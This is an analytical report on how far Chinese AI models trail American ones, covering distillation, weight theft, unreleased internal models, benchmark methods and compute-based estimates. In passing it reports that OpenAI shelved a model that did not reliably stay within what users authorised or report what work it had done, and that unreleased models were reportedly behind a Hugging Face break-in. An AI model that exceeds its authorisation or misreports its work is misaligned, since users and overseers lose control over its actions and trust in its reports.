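If AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors, copying a leading model well may matter more. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers get closer to that point with each American model they distil, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Researchers at Chinese laboratories have suggested to Hindustan Times that such self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers lack.

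### Stolen weights

A rival that steals a model's weights can close the gap at once. It gets the finished model without training anything and can run it as soon as it has enough free chips. If it steals an unreleased model, it may even have a better model than the leader's public ones. It can also generate as many answers as it likes, with the full reasoning, so the defences against distillation no longer apply.

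A rival that steals the leader's model still has fewer chips, so it can run fewer copies. The leader's next model will also restore part of the gap unless the rival steals again or uses the stolen model to speed up its own research. Fist and colleagues think foreign adversaries would prioritize stealing the weights of an American model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train their own models.

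They judge that well-resourced, state-backed attackers are already able to steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. The think tank RAND grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, and Fist and colleagues write that no commercial AI data centre is close to the top level.

Better protection for model weights looks affordable in at least some settings. RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million at full scale, and has high confidence that it could protect weights for five years. Epoch AI expects the largest new data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars each, so the secure one would cost a percent or two of that. But it would protect weights only while they stay inside it, and a developer also has to protect them during training and wherever else it runs the model for customers.

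## Unreleased models inside the laboratories

In 2026 the leading American laboratories had better models than any they had released, and public comparisons leave these out. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models as seven months behind "leading U.S. releases". The lag behind the laboratories' best internal models is probably longer, by an amount that outsiders can only estimate.

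### Why a finished model stays inside

A new model may fail the tests a developer has to run before selling it, or it may pass them before its safeguards are ready. In November 2026 Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it could get better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A very large model also uses more chips for every answer, so a company short of chips may prefer to sell smaller models trained on the large model's outputs.

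Competition can delay a release, because rivals can distil the released model, or speed it up, because every week of waiting loses sales. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models permanently for internal use, and others would stop training new ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

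Mills's sources are anonymous and gave no measure of the gap, and people who want a slowdown have a reason to stress how strong the models are. But the companies did not dispute the main claim in their replies. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned a delay to the pre-training of a recent model.

### Three models held back in 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Claude Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost it a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog that is critical of the company. In the spring, Anthropic gave selected users restricted access to a preview, and outside evaluators tested it. By the end of April, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that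 one of the latest models was so powerful that its maker would not release it. An analyst who relied on publicly available models would have underestimated the American frontier by up to four months.

**The OpenAI mathematics model.** Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI briefed the press on 8 September about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the model. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but nobody outside OpenAI could test the model on other tasks. Mills still described it as unreleased on 24 November, eleven weeks after the briefing. How long OpenAI had been using it before September is unknown.

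OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done. Most outsiders learned about the model from the news that it would not be released, which Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported on 29 September. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November.

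These delays created reserves of different value. Anthropic could use its model for four months while others could not. OpenAI's model did not reliably follow instructions, which made it less useful even to OpenAI. A government counting a rival's hidden models should ask how much useful work the rival can get from them, though a government in a crisis might accept a risk that a company would not.

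Developers also release some models to only a few customers. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A rival learns from such an announcement that the capability exists but cannot measure it, and the developer chooses which results to publish.

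In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. He had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the result. Accidents can also expose unreleased models. Mills writes that such models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

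### A published measure of one company's gap

On 22 November OpenAI released figures that directly compare its public and internal models. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures more urgent.

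The figures use the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 40 percent, because exp(−0.91) is 0.40.

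Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. After an OpenAI upgrade, a model with a score of about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. This seems to be the model behind the October manuscripts. Its score would mean that it typically assigns the correct token a probability of 47 percent.

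Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Five days after its newest release, OpenAI therefore had an unreleased model ahead of its products.

Nobody can yet convert that gap into months of progress. Perplexity covers only pre-training, and the chart shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which reasoning models improved enormously. Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little text to test on.

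### Tang Jie's argument

Some people in China also think that unreleased American models hide a growing lead. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that the gap might still be widening even though Chinese open models looked strong. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States "has many models that they have not released to the public".

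In the translated transcript, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang instead says that American models are mostly still "closed-source". Closed models alone would not hide a lead from benchmarks, because outsiders can still pay to use them and measure what they can do. ChinaTalk cut the transcript by half, so Tang may have made both points.

Tang had no inside knowledge of American laboratories, but his own company had just gone public, so he had little to gain from talking down its industry. At the same conference, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. This supports Tang's view, because a company that puts so much compute into research is more likely to have a strong unreleased model.

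The public gap did not widen much afterwards. 80,000 Hours put it at six and a half months in late 2026. If Tang was right, the gap widened inside the laboratories, and the November disclosures support his view better than anything outsiders knew in January.

### Why China's position is easier to read

80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models. Outsiders can therefore work out a model's size, calculate its perplexity on any text, and look for traces of the chips that produced it. Chinese laboratories must also test models before release, so their internal models are somewhat ahead of their published ones, but outsiders can check far more of their work.

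This openness is a policy the companies could change. According to the IEEE blog, state planners, large platforms and start-ups all have an incentive to publish because it shows visible progress. But the companies also have a financial reason to keep models secret. According to 80,000 Hours, open models are hard to make money from, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was being secretive or was short of chips, the reported reason for Zhipu's delayed releases in autumn 2026.

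If Chinese laboratories began to withhold their best models, their progress would seem to slow. American officials might conclude that export controls or the new defences against distillation were working, even though the laboratories were advancing as fast as before.

### Adding hidden months to a measured lag

The correction for unreleased models is an addition and a subtraction:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{leader's hidden months} - \text{follower's hidden months}$$

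For both the leader and the follower, hidden months are the months of ordinary progress between the laboratory's best public model and its best internal one. This can differ from how long a particular model has waited for release, because the laboratory may have built a better one since.

If the measured lag is 7 months, and the leader holds back finished models for 4 months and the follower for 1, the true lag is 7 + 4 − 1 = 10 months. The 4 months is how long Anthropic says it held back Mythos, and the 1 month is a guess for laboratories that publish soon after finishing.

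| Leader's hidden months | Follower's hidden months | True lag for a measured lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

ChinaTalk's estimate that internal models add about two months to the American lead corresponds to the second row of the table. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Every estimate in the table except the last falls within that range, so it can't be used to determine how many months are hidden.

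A net three months of hidden progress matters about as much as doubling the follower's chips. Hidden progress can also change the measured lag when neither side's real position has changed. If the true lag is 10 months, and the leader hides 4 months of progress while the follower hides 1, the measured lag is 7 months. It would rise to 11 if the leader released its best internal model, or to 10 if the follower began hiding 4 months instead of 1. In both cases an observer would report that the leader had pulled further ahead.

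### Models that help to build their successors

A laboratory can use an internal model to research its next one. The laboratory's lead might then grow while the model is still secret, because rivals have to do the same research with weaker tools.

Public figures show that laboratories have begun using their models to help build new ones, but not how much this matters. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. That share is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, a model that did all of it instantly would at most double the researcher's output, and people must still decide what to build and check the results. Amodei says that today's AI cannot build its successor without people, though it may be able to in the near future.

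According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released externally to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. This wording leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. OpenAI's pre-training improved much faster in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027.

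The lag formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, of which algorithms contribute threefold. If an internal model makes algorithmic research *s* times as fast as the follower's tools do, and the leader has it to itself for *m* months, then

$$\text{months gained} = m\,(s-1)\,\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.41\,m\,(s-1)$$

If the leader keeps a model private for four months and the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the speed-up adds 0.8 months to its lead. At three times as fast, it adds 3.2 months. The advantage compounds if the leader also keeps the next model private and that model speeds up research even more. At the modest speed-ups that OpenAI's caveat suggests, the head start matters more than the faster research it allows.

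Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses any model that advances the frontier to help make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. In the example with research three times as fast, a 90-day wait would leave about one of the four private months for research on a successor and cut the gain from 3.2 months to 0.8. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and that outsiders can't see whether it keeps the rule.

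### What developers must tell governments

American federal law required no transparency from AI companies in April 2026, according to Axios. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the voluntary White House accord of September commits its signatories to establish safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty to report internal models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from public-records requests, and because they concern risk, a developer need not say how far its internal model is ahead of its products. The European Union's AI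 Act mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, so it largely does not cover a model that an American company only uses internally.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes much broader duties. According to Mynavi News, developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and again when they begin using it internally, and authorities could block either step if the risk to society were unacceptable. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI has begun to try this with four outside groups.

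For now, a company's plans for its next model may become public sooner through its disclosures to investors. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month. Five weeks later, Amodei wrote in his essay that the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the company's motives but believes it did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

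## Why estimates of the lead disagree

Analysts who compared American and Chinese models in 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from five weeks to nine months. Some reported a gap of about 3 percent, which sounds like almost no lead. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different tests and asked different questions. Estimates based on chips and methods don't rely on these tests, but their inputs are so uncertain that they could be off by about six months either way.

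### Estimates published in 2026

The most frequently quoted figure is Epoch AI's average lead of 7 months since 2023. Over that period the lead ranged from 4 to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a shorter lag. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the institute found V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months.

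Estimates differ most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint US-UK government assessment that K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, although Moonshot claims the model is comparable to the best American ones.

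In September, Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. It put the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

Two widely quoted figures are percentages. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford University's AI Index finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3 percent from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months.

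| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford, via Rogelberg | Users' votes on the top two models | 2.7 percent |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Leading Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months |
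| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks, open against closed models | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, via China Daily | Benchmark scores | About 3 percent |
| October 2026 | Researchers, via Hindustan Times | General judgement | 3 to 6 months |
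| Autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, via Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Forecast if American curbs slow Chinese laboratories | Up to 9 months |

### Percentages and saturated tests

Stanford's 2.7 percent comes from Arena, a website where users read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. A model rated *d* points above another should win a vote with probability

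$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led China's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, which implies that users would prefer it about 56 percent of the time. Judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini at the same rate, so two models can differ greatly even when the lead in such votes is narrow.

The percentage means little because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no vote would change, but the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent.

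Test scores out of 100 bunch together near the top. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, drawn from a 2024 competition, four models scored between 93 and 96 percent, including GPT-5.5, the strongest American model CAISI tested, and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, the same four scored between 41 and 78 percent. Averaging only the tests where all four score near the top would show almost no gap between them.

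Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the lead fell from about 15 percent early in the year to 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Inc. Russia reports that on LiveBench, a public ranking, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. To turn those 2.3 points into months, we would need to know how long American models took to gain them. Inc. Russia also notes that only three Chinese models made LiveBench's top 15.

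A few weeks later the leading public models scored 65 and 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, a gap of 28 percent. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. The totals alone can't show how much each contributed to the wider gap.

CAISI avoids percentages by placing models and test questions on one scale. A model with capability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each additional 200 points on the published scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high. CAISI then looked for the American model that had performed about as well as V4 and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight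 months earlier.

V4's margin of error is 28 points, or about half a month of progress, since the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months. The choice of tests affects the estimate far more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as capable as models only two months old.

CAISI's figure is the more credible of the two. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them use private questions, which are harder for developers to train for. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check that it was running the model properly. However, outsiders can't yet repeat PortBench, and the result depends on CAISI's decision to weight five domains equally, so cyber skills, where V4 did badly, count as much as mathematics, where it did well.

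JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. Its reasons include China's engineering talent and the market share of Chinese open models, which matter for competition but don't measure what a model can do.

The two estimates for Kimi K3 also come from different tests. By scaling01's count, 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index is coding and agentic tasks, which K3 is good at. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to hard mathematics, and on Epoch's FrontierMath test K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch's a better measure of general capability.

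### Launch dates, and looking backward or forward

A backward-looking gap is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. It grows by a month every month until the follower releases a better model, even if the leader does nothing. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it were China's only laboratory, and each release cut the gap to five months, the gap would reach 11 months just before the next release. The swings are smaller when several laboratories release models in turn, but they probably still account for part of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months.

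The leader's progress also comes in steps. K3's score fell between those of two OpenAI models released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so scaling01 reports a range. A line fitted through each country's best models gave a lead of 6.1 months. Such a line smooths out the steps but would also hide a real acceleration.

The choice of date can affect an estimate of the lead as much as the models' scores do. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index. The Qwen3 model came seven months after o3's announcement and just over three months after its release.

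The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, so that range equals about five months of progress.

To estimate the future gap, scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected users on 7 April. Extending the trend of the best Chinese models gave March 2027, 11 months after Mythos, with a 90% interval of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Extending the separate trends for Moonshot and Zhipu gave a little under nine months.

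The forward-looking gap is longer because the leader has been improving faster. Scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. K3 could therefore be five months behind on the other definition while China was 11 months behind on the forward-looking one.

Other forecasts also estimate the forward gap. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that in June Elon Musk predicted a Chinese model as capable as Claude Fable in early 2027, seven to nine months later. Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long".

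That was before the November rule on rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing power. One person familiar with the company thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. On that schedule, if K4 were the first Moonshot model to match Mythos, it would arrive more than 14 months after Mythos.

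A backward-looking estimate can't include such a delay until it happens. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months comes from comparing two existing models, while "up to nine months" is a forecast about models that Chinese laboratories have yet to build, so both could be right.

### An estimate from inputs

Estimating the lead from chips and methods avoids the arguments about tests. If the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much compute, methods and shares are equal, and *g* is 15, the lag formula gives 12 months. The calculation below estimates how far off that figure could be, using illustrative error factors because nobody has measured most of them.

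The hardware error is the easiest to estimate. At the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips add between 290,000 and 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's 90% interval, for a total of about 1.5 to 2.8 million. The high total is 1.9 times the low one. At growth of 15 times a year, a 1.9-fold increase takes ln(1.9) / ln(15) years, or 2.8 months, so the estimated lead differs by about three months between the two ends of the smuggling interval.

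Rented chips widen the range. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of 600,000 to 1.8 million gives a total of 2.1 to 4.6 million H100e, which is within a factor of about 1.5 of 3.1 million. According to Mint, the Institute for Progress thinks rented chips make up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips a fifth. If the rest is the same 1.2 million, the total is about 2.2 million, near the bottom of the range. The total could also be higher, because 80,000 Hours says Chinese companies bought more than a million gaming graphics cards for AI in 2026, after these counts ended. A factor of 1.5 seems a fair allowance for these uncertainties.

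The share of compute that goes to the leading project is harder to estimate. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows that the United States and China divide their compute among research, training and deployment in similar ways, but individual companies may differ a great deal. One American proposal assumed that leading companies spend 64 percent of their compute on improving models, while the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said his company used most of its compute to serve customers. That difference could make the Chinese share half the American one. A government that pooled its chips could push the ratio the other way, so this report allows for a factor of 2 in either direction.

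The allowance for differences in algorithms is a factor of 3. That is close to the part of DeepSeek-V3's compute saving over Llama 3.1, which it matched, that ordinary progress doesn't explain. The best American laboratories keep their methods secret, so either side could have the better algorithms.

Because the three quantities multiply, their logarithms add. If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part, so the right way to combine them is to square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root:

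$$\text{error in months} = \frac{12}{\ln 15}\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} = \frac{12 \times 1.36}{2.71} \approx 6$$

| Input | Illustrative error | Natural logarithm | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Factor of 1.5 | 0.41 | ±1.8 months |
| Share in the top project | Factor of 2 | 0.69 | ±3.1 months |
| Algorithms | Factor of 3 | 1.10 | ±4.9 months |
| All three combined | Factor of 3.9 | 1.36 | ±6.0 months |

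The estimate becomes 12 ± 6 months. If all three errors were in the same direction, they would multiply to a factor of 9, and the lead could be under 3 months or as long as 22.

The errors may also be less independent than the calculation assumes. Outsiders who undercount a laboratory's chips tend to overrate its methods by the same factor, so the two mistakes cancel. The estimate is then more accurate, but only because it uses information from the models' test scores.

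The growth rate *g* is also uncertain. If *g* is 7.5, the slow case for growth in compute, a 16-fold ratio means a lead of 16.5 months. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess, *g* is 50 and the lead falls to 8.5 months. Including this uncertainty of about 4 months either way would raise the combined error from 6 months to about 7.

### Why China trails by less than its chips imply

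The compute ratio implies a lead of 12 or 13 months, but Chinese models trail by 6 or 7 in most comparisons. To account for the difference, China would need about 3.7 times as much effective compute as the hardware ratio gives it. There are several possible explanations:

- Chinese developers copy American models. The Institute for Progress attributes about 6.5 months to distillation, which would explain the whole difference. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that outputs from frontier models are a good way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that they are far from the main source of Chinese progress.
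- Chinese laboratories use their compute better. They would have to be 3.7 times as efficient as the leading American ones. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing, because laboratories with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to the United States as well.
- Effective compute grows faster than the formula assumes. At a *g* of 50, the chips imply 8.5 months. To explain the whole difference, *g* would have to be about 167, which would mean that algorithms improve more than thirtyfold a year. That is inside Ho's 80 percent range but well above his best guess.
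- American laboratories keep their best models to themselves. ChinaTalk's allowance of two months would raise the observed lag to eight or nine.
- The compute ratio is too high for the models now on sale. Laboratories trained these models on the chips they had some months earlier. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage at tenfold in August and 16-fold later in the year, though it may have counted differently. A tenfold ratio implies 10 months.
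- Tests flatter the follower. If CAISI's eight months is closer to the truth than the usual six or seven, that removes another month or two.

Together, these explanations account for more than the difference between the observed lag and the lag that chips imply. A *g* of 50 and two months of hidden American progress would explain the whole difference without any copying. DeepSeek's experiments show directly that copying works, but the difference doesn't measure its value, because the error in the lag that chips imply is just as large.

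The explanations also lead to different forecasts. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's home-grown capability, which comes from its own chips, researchers and data, from the capability it derives from the United States. The derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. If America slowed down or cut off access, China would keep the home-grown part and lose some of the rest. Either part could be the larger one when the measured lag is six months, so the lag alone can't be used to predict how China would fare.

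### Which errors matter most

The table ranks the errors by how far they could move an estimate of the lead. The sizes are rough, and those for inputs use the illustrative factors above.

| Source of error | Kind of estimate it affects | Rough size in months |
|---|---|---|
| How the two sides' methods compare | Inputs | ±5 |
| The growth rate *g* | Inputs | ±4 |
| The share of compute in the top project | Inputs | ±3 |
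| The choice of tests | Benchmarks | ±3 |
| Launch timing and the choice of dates | Benchmarks | ±2 |
| Unreleased models | Benchmarks | Adds about 2 to the American lead |
| The number of chips | Inputs | ±2 |
| Statistical error in a model's score | Benchmarks | ±0.5 for CAISI, ±2.5 for Epoch AI |

The number of chips is one of the smaller sources of uncertainty about the lead, although researchers have put great effort into counting them. Knowing the exact number on both sides would only narrow the estimate from 12 ± 6.0 months to 12 ± 5.8. Knowing exactly how the two sides' methods compare would narrow it to 12 ± 3.6.

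## When a revised estimate became an emergency

If an estimate of the American lead may be wrong by six months in either direction, most news about Chinese AI should change it very little. Yet three times since the start of 2025, a new Chinese model or a chip scandal has sent share prices down and brought warnings or new rules from Washington. Each time, later evidence changed the estimated lead by a few months at most.

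### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

According to 80,000 Hours, all of the world's most advanced AI companies were American in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, which few people outside the industry had heard of, released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which the company said it had trained for less than $6 million.

A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors feared that AI might need far less computing power than they had assumed, according to International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

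The $6 million figure was accurate but covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek had multiplied that run's chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. It stated in the same paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the later training that turned V3 into R1, whose cost DeepSeek eventually put at about $294,000. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in all.

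DeepSeek's $6 million covered only a final training run, so the fair comparison is with another final run. At the same GPU rental price, Meta's final run for Llama 3.1 would have cost about $62 million. Many people instead compared DeepSeek's figure with everything American companies spend on AI, which made the difference look enormous.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure on 26 December, a month before the crash. The main change by 27 January was that the public had noticed, because DeepSeek's free chatbot had just become the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store.

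R1 brought China unusually close for a while, arriving about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects says it came from a laboratory that took up reasoning models extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies. But the gap did not keep closing. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours still puts Chinese models about six months behind.

JPMorganChase argues that R1 "did not change the underlying competition" but revealed how much of it had been out of view. That is true of DeepSeek's talent and methods but less true of the lead, which was about the same size after the alarm as it is now. Investors also misjudged the demand for chips. Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion after the crash and $4.5 trillion in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*.

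### Kimi K3, July 2026

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell within that range. Arena users then ranked K3 above every American model for building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general ranking, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less.

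Axios published its headline the next day. By 22 July the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." The newspaper's owner, Alibaba, had also just released a strong model.

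Share prices fell around the world on 17 July. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, lost about 7 percent even though it had reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9 percent. The Nasdaq closed 1.4 percent lower, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 17* (2026), and Nvidia was down between 1 and 3 percent during the day.

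K3 was only part of the reason. Chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors thought them too expensive, Choe (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*. South Korea's main index fell more than 6 percent twice that week, and its market was closed on the day the K3 news spread. War with Iran was also raising oil prices. One analyst estimated that K3 had removed $314 billion from the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company was publicly traded, so there was no market price to check this against.

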